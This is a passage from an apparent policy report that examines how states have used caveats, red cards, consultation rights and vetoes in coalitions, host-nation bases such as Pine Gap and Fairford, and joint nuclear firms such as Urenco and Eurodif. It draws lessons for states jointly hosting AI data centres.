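Denmark works in a similar way. For *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare*, Jacobsen and Saugmann (2019) interviewed members of Danish red card teams and found that the teams now accompany fighter jets as routinely as mechanics do. The teams decide whether a Danish jet strikes, based on Denmark's reading of international law.

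### What sixteen contingents did in Afghanistan

The main source comparing countries is Saideman and Auerswald's study of ISAF from 2003 to 2009. They interviewed about 85 senior officials and officers, including two former ISAF commanders, and classed the caveats of the 16 contingents with at least 500 troops in December 2009 as tight, medium or loose. The classes are based mostly on geographic limits and limits on offensive operations. The study leaves out special forces because there was too little unclassified information about them, although some governments may use them to get around restrictions.

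Saideman and Auerswald expected governments made up of several parties to impose more caveats. Reluctant parties can demand conditions before they agree to send troops, and changing those conditions later requires every party's consent. A president, or a prime minister whose party governs alone, can set the rules with fewer compromises. The table sorts the contingents by these types of government.

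| Government | Tight caveats | Medium | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several parties | Belgium, Germany, Italy | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Denmark |
| President, or one party in office | Romania, Spain, Turkey | Australia | Britain, Poland, United States; Canada and France after first being medium |

The table differs from the original only in how it classifies Turkey. Saideman and Auerswald list Turkey with the multi-party governments, but by their own account a single party had governed it since 2002, before the period they study. With Turkey moved, tight caveats are about as common among multi-party governments (three of seven) as among the others (three of nine), but loose caveats are less common (one of seven, compared with five of nine). Sharing power seems to make loose rules unlikely without reliably producing tight ones. With so few countries, one or two reclassifications would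 change this pattern. Australia had a coalition government until 2007, and Canada had a minority government for much of the period.

Saideman and Auerswald add a second explanation for presidents and single-party governments, which is the past experience of whoever makes the decision. Their best case is Canada, whose commanders in 2002 practically had to call home each time the battle group left its base. Ray Henault, chief of the defence staff from 2001 to 2005, remembered Somalia, where Canadian soldiers had beaten a prisoner to death, and wanted to prevent misconduct. His successor, Hillier, remembered the Balkans, where strict rules had left Canadian troops unable to act. Within months, commanders in Afghanistan could act first and explain later. One of them, David Fraser, said he "never got to a boundary" under his new limits.

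France changed almost as fast. Under Jacques Chirac, its regular troops stayed in Kabul, which was relatively safe. His successor, Nicolas Sarkozy, who took office in 2007 and wanted more influence in NATO, sent a battalion to the more dangerous province of Kapisa. The timing of both changes supports the emphasis on individuals. But Saideman and Auerswald developed this part of their explanation from the interviews, so the same cases are not an independent test of it.

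Public opinion and the threat of terrorism explain caveats less well than institutions do. Average support for the mission was 21% in Poland, which had loose rules, and 38% in Germany, which had tight ones. Spain kept tight rules although terrorists linked to al-Qaeda had killed 191 people there in 2004, and British rules did not change after the London bombings of 2005. Ray (2020), in *(Somewhat) Willing & Able*, attributes caveats to a country's sensitivity to casualties and the weight it gives to protecting civilians. This need not contradict the argument about institutions, because German officers put avoiding casualties above everything else, and Saideman and Auerswald trace that priority to the government's need to keep parliament's support.

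Caveats applied to a sizeable minority of the force. By the study's troop figures, the six contingents with tight caveats had about 11,700 of the roughly 80,800 soldiers in the 16 contingents, or 14%. Including those with medium caveats raises the share to 20%. Without the Americans, who supplied more than half the soldiers, the shares rise to 33% and 46%. Kingsley (2014), in *Fighting Against Allies*, estimates that caveats constrained about a quarter of ISAF throughout 2002–2012, not far from the 20% here.

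Counts of the caveats themselves differ more. Two senior NATO generals, one in 2006 and the other in 2008, put the number of known restrictions between 50 and 80. Kingsley found more than 200, using material that included leaked American diplomatic cables. Her total covers a decade, and some of those caveats had ended before others began. Neither figure measures how often caveats hindered operations.

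### Refusals that nobody has counted

Saideman and Auerswald measure permission to refuse tasks but do not count refusals. According to Mello and Saideman, the main obstacle to such a count is that national restrictions, and information on how contingents observe them, are often classified.

Coalitions have other reasons for not disclosing what each member does. In October 2014, after Denmark's first strikes against the Islamic State, the American command stopped naming the countries behind each day's strikes. By March 2015 it no longer separated American strikes from those of its partners. A Danish colonel explained, "We prefer to hide in the crowd." The public therefore has little hope of learning which country refused to carry out a particular strike.

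In November 2015 an American air force official told The Hill, a Washington news site, that three-quarters of bombing flights in the same campaign were returning without dropping a weapon. He blamed the policy of avoiding all civilian deaths. The figure does not measure how often states used red cards, since a flight can also return with its bombs because the pilot found no suitable target.

The remaining evidence is testimony from commanders, whose experiences differed widely. The Canadian colonel often refused Hillier in 2004, while Tim Grant, who led the Canadian contingent after the rules had loosened, never had to reject a NATO request because of limits set at home. German officials said NATO commanders had never asked German troops to help allies outside the north, where Germany was in charge. Officers from allied countries disputed this, and commanders who knew the German limits had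 little reason to ask.

The evidence on Kosovo also does not show how often states refused. General accounts of the 1999 campaign describe the larger allies reviewing sensitive targets and France objecting to some in Belgrade, but they cover particular disputes and do not give the total number of targets reviewed. According to Mello and Saideman, the Bush administration learned from this experience to avoid NATO and rely on looser coalitions. It faced the same problems in Iraq, where some partners restricted their troops and others left early.

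### Calling home

An officer who cannot decide alone may have a right of reference. The right is usually traced to commanders in the Second World War who led forces from the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the British Empire. The standard histories give most attention to Thomas Blamey, who led the Australian troops in the Middle East. His charter from the Australian government kept the force together under his command and let him take disputes with his British superiors directly to its ministers.

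Blamey used this right in 1941 over Tobruk, the besieged Libyan port where Australians formed much of the garrison. He wanted them withdrawn so they could recover and rejoin the rest of the force. The British commander objected that replacing them by sea would disrupt his coming offensive, and Churchill asked the Australians to reconsider. Three successive Australian prime ministers held to the request. Ships took most of the Australians out between August and October, and a few stayed until the siege ended.

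In February 1942 Australia refused again, this time without a commander referring the matter to his government. Churchill wanted an Australian division that was sailing home from the Middle East to go to Burma instead, and the Australian prime minister, John Curtin, refused. Churchill had already turned the ships towards Burma without Australia's consent, and he backed down after Curtin insisted. Britain controlled the route, but it still needed Australian troops for the rest of the war. This account follows the familiar outline in general histories, and anyone who wanted to copy the charter would need to check its exact wording.

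Modern evidence suggests that referring an order home more often delays an operation than stops it. Andrew Leslie, who commanded the Canadian contingent in 2003, needed Ottawa's permission for operations that carried a significant chance of casualties or unintended damage. He told Saideman and Auerswald that he almost always received it, often at once. His successor in Kabul, Jocelyn Lacroix, sometimes waited 24 hours or more. On a few occasions he had to find other troops while Ottawa deliberated, so the delay had the same effect as a refusal.

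France had a similar experience in the summer of 2008, after a mass prison break in southern Afghanistan. French mentors had to phone Paris for permission before accompanying the Afghan battalion they were training. Paris agreed to everything, but Canadian officers said that the mentors and the battalion arrived about a day late, which significantly affected an important operation.

### A shared aircraft fleet without its German crews

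In these cases each country refused the use of its own soldiers or aircraft. NATO's AWACS radar planes are closer to a shared data centre, because member states own the fleet jointly and fly it with mixed crews. The planes track other aircraft over long distances, and their main base is at Geilenkirchen in Germany.

In March 2011 Germany abstained when the UN Security Council authorised force in Libya. According to accounts published at the time, it then withdrew its crew members from the AWACS aircraft NATO was using for the operation. Other NATO members filled their places, and the fleet kept flying. Germany also agreed to provide crew for AWACS flights over Afghanistan, which relieved its allies of some of the work.

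The withdrawal was unsurprising because German law requires parliament to approve armed deployments abroad. Saideman and Auerswald note that parliament has sometimes passed special mandates for particular systems, including AWACS. Without a mandate for Libya, the government could not leave its crews in place.

Germany kept its own people out of the war, but the jointly owned aircraft kept flying because its allies had enough trained people to replace the German crews. Contributing crews therefore gave Germany no power over the aircraft. It is less clear how close the allies came to running short, though the offer over Afghanistan suggests that the extra work was a burden. The same withdrawal might have grounded some of the planes in a longer campaign or if the crews had been more specialised. Germany also left the base at Geilenkirchen open. Closing it would have put far more pressure on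 the fleet, but it would also have done far more damage to Germany's standing in the alliance.

A state that pools AI engineers would be in Germany's position if its partners could run the system without its staff.

### Do caveats cripple coalitions?

Many commanders regard caveats as a serious problem in coalition warfare. Kingsley makes the strongest case against them, arguing that they slowed ISAF's progress, divided the force, helped the insurgents and left some contingents unable to protect Afghans. She concludes that caveats could guarantee disunity in any operation where they exist. John Craddock, an American general, said that they "increase the risk to every service member deployed in Afghanistan".

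There is good evidence that some caveats did harm. When an Afghan battalion that German soldiers were mentoring moved out of the north, the mentors stayed behind. They had helped to arrange artillery and air support, so the battalion lost that help as it went into heavier fighting. Other contingents carried more of the risk, and soldiers coined the insult "rations consumers" for troops who used supplies but contributed little.

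The usual argument for caveats, which Mello notes, is that they let countries take part when they would otherwise stay out. The German and Norwegian aircraft over Kosovo fit this argument. Saideman and Auerswald say that when the parties in a coalition government cannot compromise, the country may not deploy at all, or the government may fall. They cite the Dutch cabinet, which fell in 2010 over a disagreement about Afghanistan.

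Judging the complaint requires knowing what each country would have done if its partners had refused to accept conditions. Kingsley compares ISAF with a unified force of the same size. If half of the restricted troops would otherwise have stayed at home, a smaller force is the more realistic comparison. Even restricted troops can free others for harder work. When France moved its battalion to Kapisa, some American units could leave for the south, where commanders needed them most. But a restricted contingent adds less than its size suggests. Hillier thought that one in southern Afghanistan would have no effect on the fighting and might meet with disaster. Other officers thought it could at least guard bases.

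The reply also wrongly assumes that every caveat was a condition of joining. Canadian officers had set their country's limits largely among themselves, without a request from parliament. Canada dropped most of these limits in 2005 and stayed in the war for years. In April 2009 Germany's defence minister lifted some restrictions on offensive operations without telling parliament's defence committee, whose members were surprised to learn of it in July. German troops could stay under the looser rules, at least for a time. The reply is stronger for limits that a parliament or a coalition partner has demanded, such as the ban on German involvement in Operation Enduring Freedom.

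Restrictions can also protect civilians. Research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which Defense One's article draws on, found that cautious members can veto strikes likely to kill civilians. It also found that poorly understood caveats can make such deaths more likely, and that heavily restricted troops may be unprepared for the combat they meet.

It is less certain whether governments suffer for refusing. Saideman and Auerswald report from several interviews that flexible contingents had more say. They conclude that Canada seems to have had more influence in Afghanistan than Germany, although Germany had more troops there. Seven years later, Mello and Saideman still listed as open questions whether allies are really punished for doing less and how long the United States remembers who did what.

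## What has consultation been worth to states that host an ally's systems?

The commander of a national contingent in a coalition can refuse a task because the soldiers and aircraft belong to his own state. A host state has less to withhold if its ally brings the equipment and staff and needs only the land. Satellite ground stations and radio transmitters of this kind are the military sites most like a foreign-run data centre, because they stand on one state's soil and carry signals that another controls. Australia has hosted them since the 1960s. One of its main parties first demanded joint control of them but settled for notice and consultation once in government.

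### The veto that Australia gave up

In 1963 Robert Menzies's government agreed to let the United States build a naval radio station at North West Cape in Western Australia. The station would relay orders to American submarines, including orders to fire nuclear missiles, and Menzies did not ask for significant control over it. The Labor opposition objected and called a special conference that March. According to *Since Australia hosts US facilities, we need a joint war plan* (2025), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, the 36 delegates voted 19 to 17 to accept the station if the two countries controlled it jointly, no weapons were kept there, and the agreement did not automatically commit Australia to a war.

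Labor won office in 1972 under Gough Whitlam and found that it could not meet its own conditions. If a submarine fired on an order that had passed through North West Cape, Australia would have helped in the attack whether or not its ministers approved. Australia could prevent that only by controlling the messages, which Washington would never have accepted. Nuclear deterrence requires an enemy to believe that a firing order will get through, and a host able to block the order would weaken that belief.

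In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States feared that the Soviet Union would intervene and raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. Australia's prime minister, Gough Whitlam, later discovered that Pine Gap, a satellite ground station near Alice Springs, had gone on nuclear alert without anyone telling him, according to *The Myth of a 'Joint' Pine Gap*, an article in Declassified Australia, a news outlet critical of the bases. General histories more often connect the episode with North West Cape, another base in Australia. In both versions Whitlam knew nothing at the time, so he could not have objected even if he had held a veto.

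Three months later Whitlam's defence minister, Lance Barnard, held talks with the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger. Australia accepted that a veto was not viable, especially over orders to fire nuclear missiles. In return Barnard obtained an assurance of timely notice and meaningful consultation on strategic and operational questions connected with North West Cape. This addressed the problem of October, when Whitlam had received no notice. It is unclear how much the alert contributed, because The Strategist traces the talks to Labor's conditions of 1963 and does not mention the alert.

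### Agreeing to a function without agreeing to each task

The policy that grew out of these talks is called *full knowledge and concurrence*. Under it, Australia knows every function that a joint site performs and has agreed to each one, but it does not have to know about or approve each task. Declassified Australia reports that the present defence minister, Richard Marles, accepts that "knowledge" does not cover every detail and that "concurrence" does not necessarily mean approval of a particular action.

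For example, Australia's consent to the function of detecting missile launches covers the task of watching western Iran on a certain night and telling American commanders which launchers have just fired. It covers that task even in a war that Australia opposes. If Westland had agreed to "image analysis" in Northland's data centre, its consent would likewise cover both making flood maps and searching for bombing targets.

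Bob Hawke, who became prime minister in 1983, extended the policy to Pine Gap and to Nurrungar, a ground station in South Australia for satellites that detect missile launches. His defence minister, Kim Beazley, asked for and received more regular American briefings, including on plans for nuclear war. The briefings fit Aghion and Tirole's point that people may be franker with a party that has no veto, though nobody can know what Washington would have told Australia if it had held one.

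Cabinet papers from 1997 give a partial view of how ministers applied the policy. *Hiding from the Light* (Tanter, 2019) examines the papers as released by the National Archives of Australia, with more than a third of the main submission blacked out. The United States wanted to close Nurrungar and build a smaller relay station at Pine Gap. In the submission, ministers were told to consider whether the station's functions would closely match Australian interests, and whether Australians would be involved enough to give the government effective full knowledge and concurrence. A committee of senior ministers approved the plan on the understanding that Australia could use the system for its own forces and contribute to its missions. The committee also expected Australians to receive posts at the mission control centre in the United States.

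Those posts were important because the new design moved some of the work abroad. Nurrungar had processed the satellites' data in Australia. The antennas at Pine Gap send the data to a control centre near Denver, Colorado, where staff turn the signals into missile warnings. Some of the processed data comes back to Australia, and an Australian air force unit uses it to produce intelligence for the country's own needs. A state that hosts AI chips could similarly lose sight of how they are used if its partner ran, from abroad, the software that assigns their jobs.

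Consultation gave Australia briefings, posts and a share of the intelligence. Neither The Strategist nor Declassified Australia names an American operation that changed because Australia objected. That doesn't prove Australia had no influence, just as an unused veto doesn't prove a lack of influence.

### Pine Gap and the strikes on Iran

On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. When reporters repeatedly asked the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, about his country's involvement the next day, he said, "We are upfront, but we don't talk about intelligence," and called the strikes unilateral American action. In *Involvement in US strikes on Iran could make Australia a target* (Doherty and Jervis-Bardy, 2025), Richard Tanter, the researcher who had analysed the cabinet papers, thought it realistic that Pine Gap had been involved in some way. The site serves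 satellites that intercept signals and others, some of them over the Middle East, that detect the heat of missile launches. Tanter said the warning data goes straight to the United States without Australian intervention. He found it "very implausible" that Australia had any effective control over what the satellites did, let alone a veto.

The same dispute returned when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In *Australia's Deepening Involvement in US War on Iran* (2026), Peter Cronau, who also wrote the Declassified Australia article, argued that the government could call Australia "not involved" only if involvement meant nothing but dropping bombs. He pointed to Pine Gap and to a Wedgetail surveillance plane that Australia was sending to help defend the Gulf states. To help intercept a missile, the plane's crew must track where it came from, and that information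 can also guide an attack on the launcher.

Australia has more control over the Wedgetail than over Pine Gap. It owns the plane and could recall it or restrict its data, as Germany restricted the reconnaissance pictures it took over Afghanistan. The satellites that Pine Gap serves are American. Neither critic has public evidence of what Pine Gap contributed to the strikes. Both argue from what the site is known to do, which makes some contribution likely but leaves its size unknown.

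Marles defends the arrangement by saying that the joint sites are "truly joint in nature" and that Australians make up half of Pine Gap's staff. Cameron Ashe, a former Australian deputy chief of the site, has said that he shared responsibility for all its operations with the American chief. Declassified Australia disputes what the staff figure means. Using estimates from 2015 and 2016, it counts about 50 Australian officials among the roughly 180 people of both nationalities who collect and analyse intelligence or manage missions. Many of the other Australians are police officers, cleaners, caterers or maintenance workers.

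On these rough numbers, Australian officials fill a little over a quarter of the operational jobs. Some Australians direct whole shifts, so the Australian government would probably notice if the site took on a new function. That supports its claim to know what the site does. But these jobs give Australia no means of stopping a task, because the chief is always an American, the Australian deputy does not decide tasking, and the United States controls the satellites and the software that collects the signals. Declassified Australia also emphasizes that a leaked American document refers to Australia's "compliance" instead of its "concurrence". That one word is weak evidence that the United States expects obedience, especially since the same sentence rules out any use of the site without Australia's full knowledge.

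Secrecy also makes it harder for a consulted government to use what it learns. In February 2023 an Australian senator asked whether the American B-52 bombers due to visit a northern air base would be nuclear-capable. Scappatura and Tanter (2026) recount in *Performing Fealty in a Nuclear Alliance* that officials declined to say, citing the American policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons. The United States had already given Russia details of its B-52 fleet under an arms-control treaty. A government that will not discuss such a basic fact in parliament can hardly rally public support for an objection to something more sensitive.

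### Consent to the use of British bases

Britain has a stronger right on paper. In January 1952 Winston Churchill and President Truman announced that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments. They did not explain what would happen if the governments disagreed. When American cruise missiles arrived in the 1980s, critics wanted a second launch key in British hands, but Margaret Thatcher's government relied on the 1952 understanding, so Britain had no device to enforce it.

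In April 1986 President Reagan asked Thatcher to let American bombers based in England attack Libya, after a bomb at a Berlin nightclub killed American soldiers. According to Thatcher's account, she questioned the legal case before agreeing to strikes on targets linked to terrorism. She reserved the right to decide on any later raid. France and Spain refused to let the bombers cross their airspace, so the crews took a much longer route around both countries. Because the request was for a single raid on a known country for a stated reason, Thatcher could make her consent fairly specific, though it gave Britain no control over where the bombs fell.

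The war with Iran in 2026 put the right under more strain, because the United States wanted to use the bases for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What the United States wanted | Britain's answer |
|---|---|---|
| February | Use of the bases for a first strike on Iran | Refused, according to press reports |
| 1 March | Strikes on missile facilities used to attack countries in the region | Allowed |
| 20 March | Strikes on missile sites threatening ships in the Strait of Hormuz | Allowed |
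| July | Continued use after American attacks had resumed | Allowed within the existing limits, according to press reports |

The bases were Fairford, in the west of England, and Diego Garcia, a British-controlled island in the Indian Ocean. *Britain blocking use of air bases Trump says would be needed* (Lendon, 2026) describes the reported refusal. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, was concerned that a pre-emptive attack could break international law and that Britain would share responsibility for it. The refusal kept the bases out of the first strikes, as the government later confirmed, but didn't prevent the war. American bombers arrived at Fairford only after Britain changed its answer. Eighteen landed between 6 and 13 March, according to *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026), a briefing by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that opposes the strikes.

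The day after a phone call with Starmer in February, President Trump publicly withdrew his support for a British plan to hand the Chagos Islands, which include Diego Garcia, to Mauritius. Trump had opposed the plan before, so Britain's refusal may not have been his only reason, but he wrote at the same time that he might need both bases against Iran. This is some evidence on the question that Mello and Saideman left open, whether allies face consequences for doing less.

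Starmer changed his answer after Iran attacked countries across the region. He told Parliament that destroying the missiles at source was the only way to stop the attacks (Starmer, *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran*, 2026). American pressure may also have influenced him. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) presumes that the government's legal reasoning was partly meant to soothe Trump's anger at the first refusal.

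Consent to a purpose did not settle who would check each target. Asked whether Britain could approve or refuse individual targets, the junior defence minister Al Carns (2026) restated the limited purpose in *Iran*, a written answer to Parliament, and declined to comment further on security grounds. The foreign secretary had already answered a similar question by referring to "longstanding operational arrangements", according to a letter from Human Rights Watch (2026) to the attorney general. Drone Wars UK thinks it unlikely that British officers could stop an American aircraft on an American mission, even if they could hold back a British one with a red card. In the 2003 Iraq war, bombers from Fairford received their targets from controllers after joining a pool of aircraft over the country. The group does not know whether the same happened in 2026, but if it did, British officials at Fairford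 could not have checked the targets before take-off.

The permission initially covered only missile facilities used against countries that had stayed out of the conflict. Even a British officer with the target list would have found this limit hard to apply. Chatham House points out that Iran had presumably used some of the same facilities against Israel and American forces, and that pilots might find it hard to accept that they could not protect their own side.

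In practice, British consent in March 2026 resembled Australian concurrence, since Britain approved a category of targets and the United States apparently chose among them. Starmer had one advantage over an Australian prime minister, because he set the category during the war, in answer to a specific request, and could revise it as events changed. When Andy Burnham succeeded him in July, IBTimes UK's *Burnham Approves Continued US Use of British Bases for Some Defensive Strikes* reported that ministers had reviewed the permission again and that Burnham had kept it.

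Knowing more can also expose a host to legal risk. Under the international law on state responsibility, a state can be liable if it knowingly helps another to commit an unlawful act. Human Rights Watch argues that Britain showed its influence by setting conditions and so had a particular duty to ensure that the United States followed the laws of war. But a minister who reviewed every target would gain the knowledge that liability depends on. Some governments may therefore prefer to approve purposes and leave the targets to their ally, which would weaken the first condition for an effective refusal in the earlier probability test.

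Refusing to let an ally attack from its territory does not reliably protect the host from retaliation. Chatham House notes that Gulf states with American bases insisted that they had not allowed attacks on Iran from their territory, and Iran struck them anyway. Australian governments have acknowledged a similar danger since at least 1984, when Prime Minister Bob Hawke told parliament that the joint US-Australian sites brought some added risk of nuclear attack. Consultation with Washington cannot remove that risk, because the risk depends on what an enemy believes about the sites.

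### Canada's two-day delay

In 1958 Canada and the United States formally placed their air defences under a joint command, NORAD, with an American commander and a Canadian deputy. The two governments promised each other the fullest possible consultation. This arrangement was severely tested in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba.

According to the standard histories, an American envoy briefed the Canadian prime minister, John Diefenbaker, about two hours before President Kennedy announced the discovery on television on 22 October. The United States raised the alert level of its forces and asked Canada to do the same with its NORAD forces. Diefenbaker hesitated, and his cabinet did not give formal approval until 24 October. By then the defence minister, Douglas Harkness, had quietly ordered most of the measures on his own authority.

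The delay applied only to Canadian forces, and the Americans went on alert without waiting for Ottawa. Even the Canadian forces were largely ready before the cabinet agreed, because officers and a minister who worked closely with the Americans were unwilling to wait. Diefenbaker's case complicates the idea of a state's willingness to refuse, since the prime minister and the people who carried out his decisions wanted different things. He also received notice too late to influence Kennedy's plan, so the promise of consultation was worth little to him. His government fell the following February in a wider defence quarrel, mainly over whether to accept American nuclear warheads.

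### Why a runway differs from a data stream

Starmer's February refusal worked without British soldiers blocking the runway at Fairford, largely because the United States could not have broken it unnoticed. When the first bombers left for Iran on 10 March, after Britain had given permission, an aviation enthusiast filmed them and put the video online. The US Air Force kept most later flights off public trackers and put up screens to hide the loading of weapons, but it could not hide the bombers' presence. By contrast, nobody outside Pine Gap can see when a satellite starts to watch a different place.

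What happens if the host does nothing also depends on the kind of site. Bombers stay away until Britain gives them permission to arrive. Data flows at Pine Gap every day under an agreement that Australia made decades ago, and it continues to flow if Canberra does nothing. In the earlier bargaining model, inaction therefore favours the host in the case of the runway and the ally in the case of the data stream.

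Britain could also allow one kind of mission and refuse another. Pine Gap's equipment supports early warning of nuclear attack, arms-control monitoring, intelligence for Australia's own forces and probably American targeting. Australia cannot end any support for targeting and keep the rest. The Strategist concludes that Australia could avoid being treated as a party to an American war only by ending the agreements and closing the joint sites. That would also end the intelligence and missile warnings that Australia receives.

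An ally is most willing to grant a host a veto when a refusal would do the ally little harm. The United States can do without a particular runway more easily than a missile warning. Its bombers reached Libya in 1986 without crossing France, and it began the war on Iran in 2026 without British bases. A missile warning is useful only if it reaches the president within minutes, so Washington has a strong reason to refuse any arrangement that would let a host delay it.

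In October 2024, Australia gave American aircraft access and overflight rights in the north for a strike on Houthi forces in Yemen, a decision made for that operation. The two countries are now expanding air bases at Tindal and Darwin for visiting American bombers. The Strategist argues that "full knowledge and concurrence" is unfit for combat forces, because a government must decide whether they may fight from its soil. It proposes joint war planning, so that Australia can state its conditions before a crisis. Joint planning would give Australia an earlier say, but an ally that had built its plans around Australian bases would also resent a late refusal much more.

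States can withhold data when they collect it themselves. In late 2025 Britain reportedly paused some intelligence-sharing about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it feared American forces would use it for unlawful strikes. British agencies held that intelligence and could stop sending it, though they could not recall what they had already sent. Australia cannot do the same with signals from an American satellite that pass through American equipment on their way to Colorado.

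A shared AI data centre would contain both kinds of use. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and draws electricity that the host can meter. A host could therefore ask for consent to each large training run, much as Britain does for a bomber deployment. Once the model is in use, it may answer thousands of requests an hour that look alike from outside. Unless the host can inspect the requests, it can consent only to the model's general functions, as Australia does at Pine Gap.

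## Have partners used their vetoes in joint industrial and space programmes?

Britain was able to keep American bombers out of Fairford in February 2026 because it knew about them in advance and they needed its permission to land. A partner in a joint industrial programme is often as well placed to block the others from selling what they have made, because a sale has a named buyer, takes months to negotiate and needs a licence before the goods leave the country. Governments have repeatedly and publicly stopped such sales. There is much less public evidence of vetoes over how partners use a shared facility, and the public record of the International Space Station seems to contain no refusal under its peaceful-use clause.

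### A uranium company with three vetoes

Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, enriches uranium, meaning it raises the share of the isotope that splits in a reactor. Its centrifuges could also make uranium for bombs, so the three governments wanted a say over every foreign customer. They signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo in March 1970, and the UK Government published it as the *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971).

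Article II of the treaty sets up a Joint Committee in which each country has one representative and one vote, and all decisions must be unanimous. The committee rules on any proposal to send equipment, materials or technical information outside the three countries, or to license the technology there. It also approves the sites of major plants, and the companies must carry out its directives. An export does not go ahead if one government votes no or the committee reaches no decision.

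Other clauses in the Treaty of Almelo make it hard for partners to get around a refusal. No partner may exploit centrifuge enrichment commercially outside the joint enterprise, so West Germany could not lawfully respond to a Dutch refusal by setting up its own centrifuge company. By contrast, when the Netherlands turned down an air strike, the coalition commander could ask another air force. West Germany could not leave the treaty quickly either, because it took effect in July 1971 and no partner could give notice of withdrawal for ten years, after which leaving took another year.

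In 1978 Urenco's contract to supply enriched uranium to Brazil tested the unanimity rule. West Germany had agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil reactors and the technology to make and reprocess their fuel. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which a state can use in a bomb, from used fuel, and Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Urenco's contract covered fuel for two of the reactors, Angra II and III, from 1981.

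The Dutch government pressed for stricter terms throughout the negotiations, especially on plutonium storage, according to the CIA's *The National Intelligence Daily* (1978), a briefing for senior American officials. In January 1978, Brazil agreed that plutonium from Urenco's fuel would be stored under a scheme of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material. If the agency had no scheme in time, a special arrangement on the same principles would apply, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, *Brazil Uranium Supplies*).

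Around the start of February the Dutch parliament approved a larger plant at Almelo, but it demanded a new safeguards agreement with Brazil before Urenco delivered any fuel. The CIA expected Britain and West Germany to oppose further demands. On 20 March an MP asked the British energy secretary, Tony Benn, whether he would use his own veto to stop the exports. Benn answered that there was "no need for a veto" because he considered the existing terms adequate (Hansard, 1978).

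On 1 September the Netherlands and Brazil exchanged notes, reproduced in the Dutch treaty series, *Tractatenblad* (1978). The three partners and Brazil agreed to promote an IAEA plutonium storage scheme that would apply to all countries. If none existed when Brazil was ready to reprocess Urenco's fuel, the plutonium would still go into storage. Three days later the Dutch embassy in Bonn sent the notes to the German government and proposed terms for the exports and for later generations of nuclear material, according to *Briefwisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1978).

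The Dutch therefore obtained the condition on plutonium they had sought from the start. The September notes closely follow the terms Brazil had already accepted, so it is less clear what the Dutch parliament added after January. The main addition may have been a formal commitment by Brazil to the Netherlands itself. The dispute delayed Dutch approval by about seven months, but it probably did not delay any fuel, since deliveries were not due until 1981.

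There is little evidence of pressure from the partners. The CIA's forecast and Benn's answer suggest that Britain considered the matter closed, but neither is evidence of a threat. West Germany had more at stake because its reactor sale needed a fuel supply. Nobody cast a veto, but the terms moved towards the partner most likely to refuse, as the bargaining model predicts when a holder is willing to use its veto.

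The Dutch concern about later generations of material also applies to AI. A partner with a copy of a shared model can train a new model on its output, so a right of consent that covered only the original would soon lose much of its value.

Nobody has had to apply the plutonium condition. Angra II did not start generating electricity until 2000, and Brazil never built the commercial reprocessing plant it had planned. The veto over technical information failed. According to the standard histories, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the mid-1970s and used them in its nuclear weapons programme. The Joint Committee never voted on this, because it could refuse only transfers that somebody proposed. Model weights carry the same risk, because an employee with access can copy them.

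### What Iran got for its money

Eurodif, another enrichment company, had its plant in France and several foreign shareholders, including Iran. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the Shah lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, and in return Iran could buy 10% of the enriched uranium. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment.

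Iran held its stake in Eurodif through Sofidif, a joint company with France. Sofidif owned 25% of Eurodif and Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, according to a report quoted in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, so Iran's indirect share was 10%. France held 43%, including its share through Sofidif. French law alone governed the plant's operation, and only France had access to the enrichment technology. According to Arms Control Today, this left the other partners without information they needed to judge investments in the plant.

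Iran was the first to cancel the arrangement. After the 1979 revolution, Ayatollah Khomeini had little interest in nuclear power, and Iran stopped paying. Iran then demanded its loan back, while France claimed compensation for the orders the Shah had placed. In one French court case, published as *Société Eurodif and Others* (2021), the companies tried to seize the loan repayments due to Iran as security for their claims.

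By July 1991 Iran wanted fuel again. French newspapers reported that month that it had asked for enriched uranium as a condition of settling the dispute, and that France had refused. Iran had no working nuclear power station at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France argued that the supply contract had expired in 1990. The settlement at the end of 1991 gave Iran $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, but no fuel. American consumer prices had risen to about 2.8 times their 1974 level, so in real terms Iran got back much less than it had lent.

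Iran kept its shares. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium, and that Sofidif could take part in Eurodif's supervisory board and pass on dividends. By 2007 Iran could not collect its dividend either, because a UN Security Council resolution had frozen the funds of its atomic energy organisation and France would not authorise the payment.

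The two companies gave their partners very different positions:

| | Partner in Urenco under the Treaty of Almelo | Iran in Eurodif after 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | Right to an equal share | About 10%, held indirectly |
| Technology | Joint research and shared information | No access |
| Fuel | The companies must meet its orders if it covers any missing finance | No right to take any |
| Sales to outsiders | Needs every partner's consent | No veto |
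| Disputes | Committee, then governments, then arbitration unless a partner objects on security grounds | Courts and bargaining with France |

The fuel clause in the Treaty of Almelo lets a partner make Urenco expand, which a veto cannot do. If Urenco lacks the capacity for a Dutch order, for example, the Netherlands can require it to build more by providing whatever finance the companies and the other partners do not. Urenco has also had plants in all three partner countries since the 1980s, when Gronau in Germany joined Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in Britain. A partner that fell out with the others would therefore still have centrifuges and trained staff at home.

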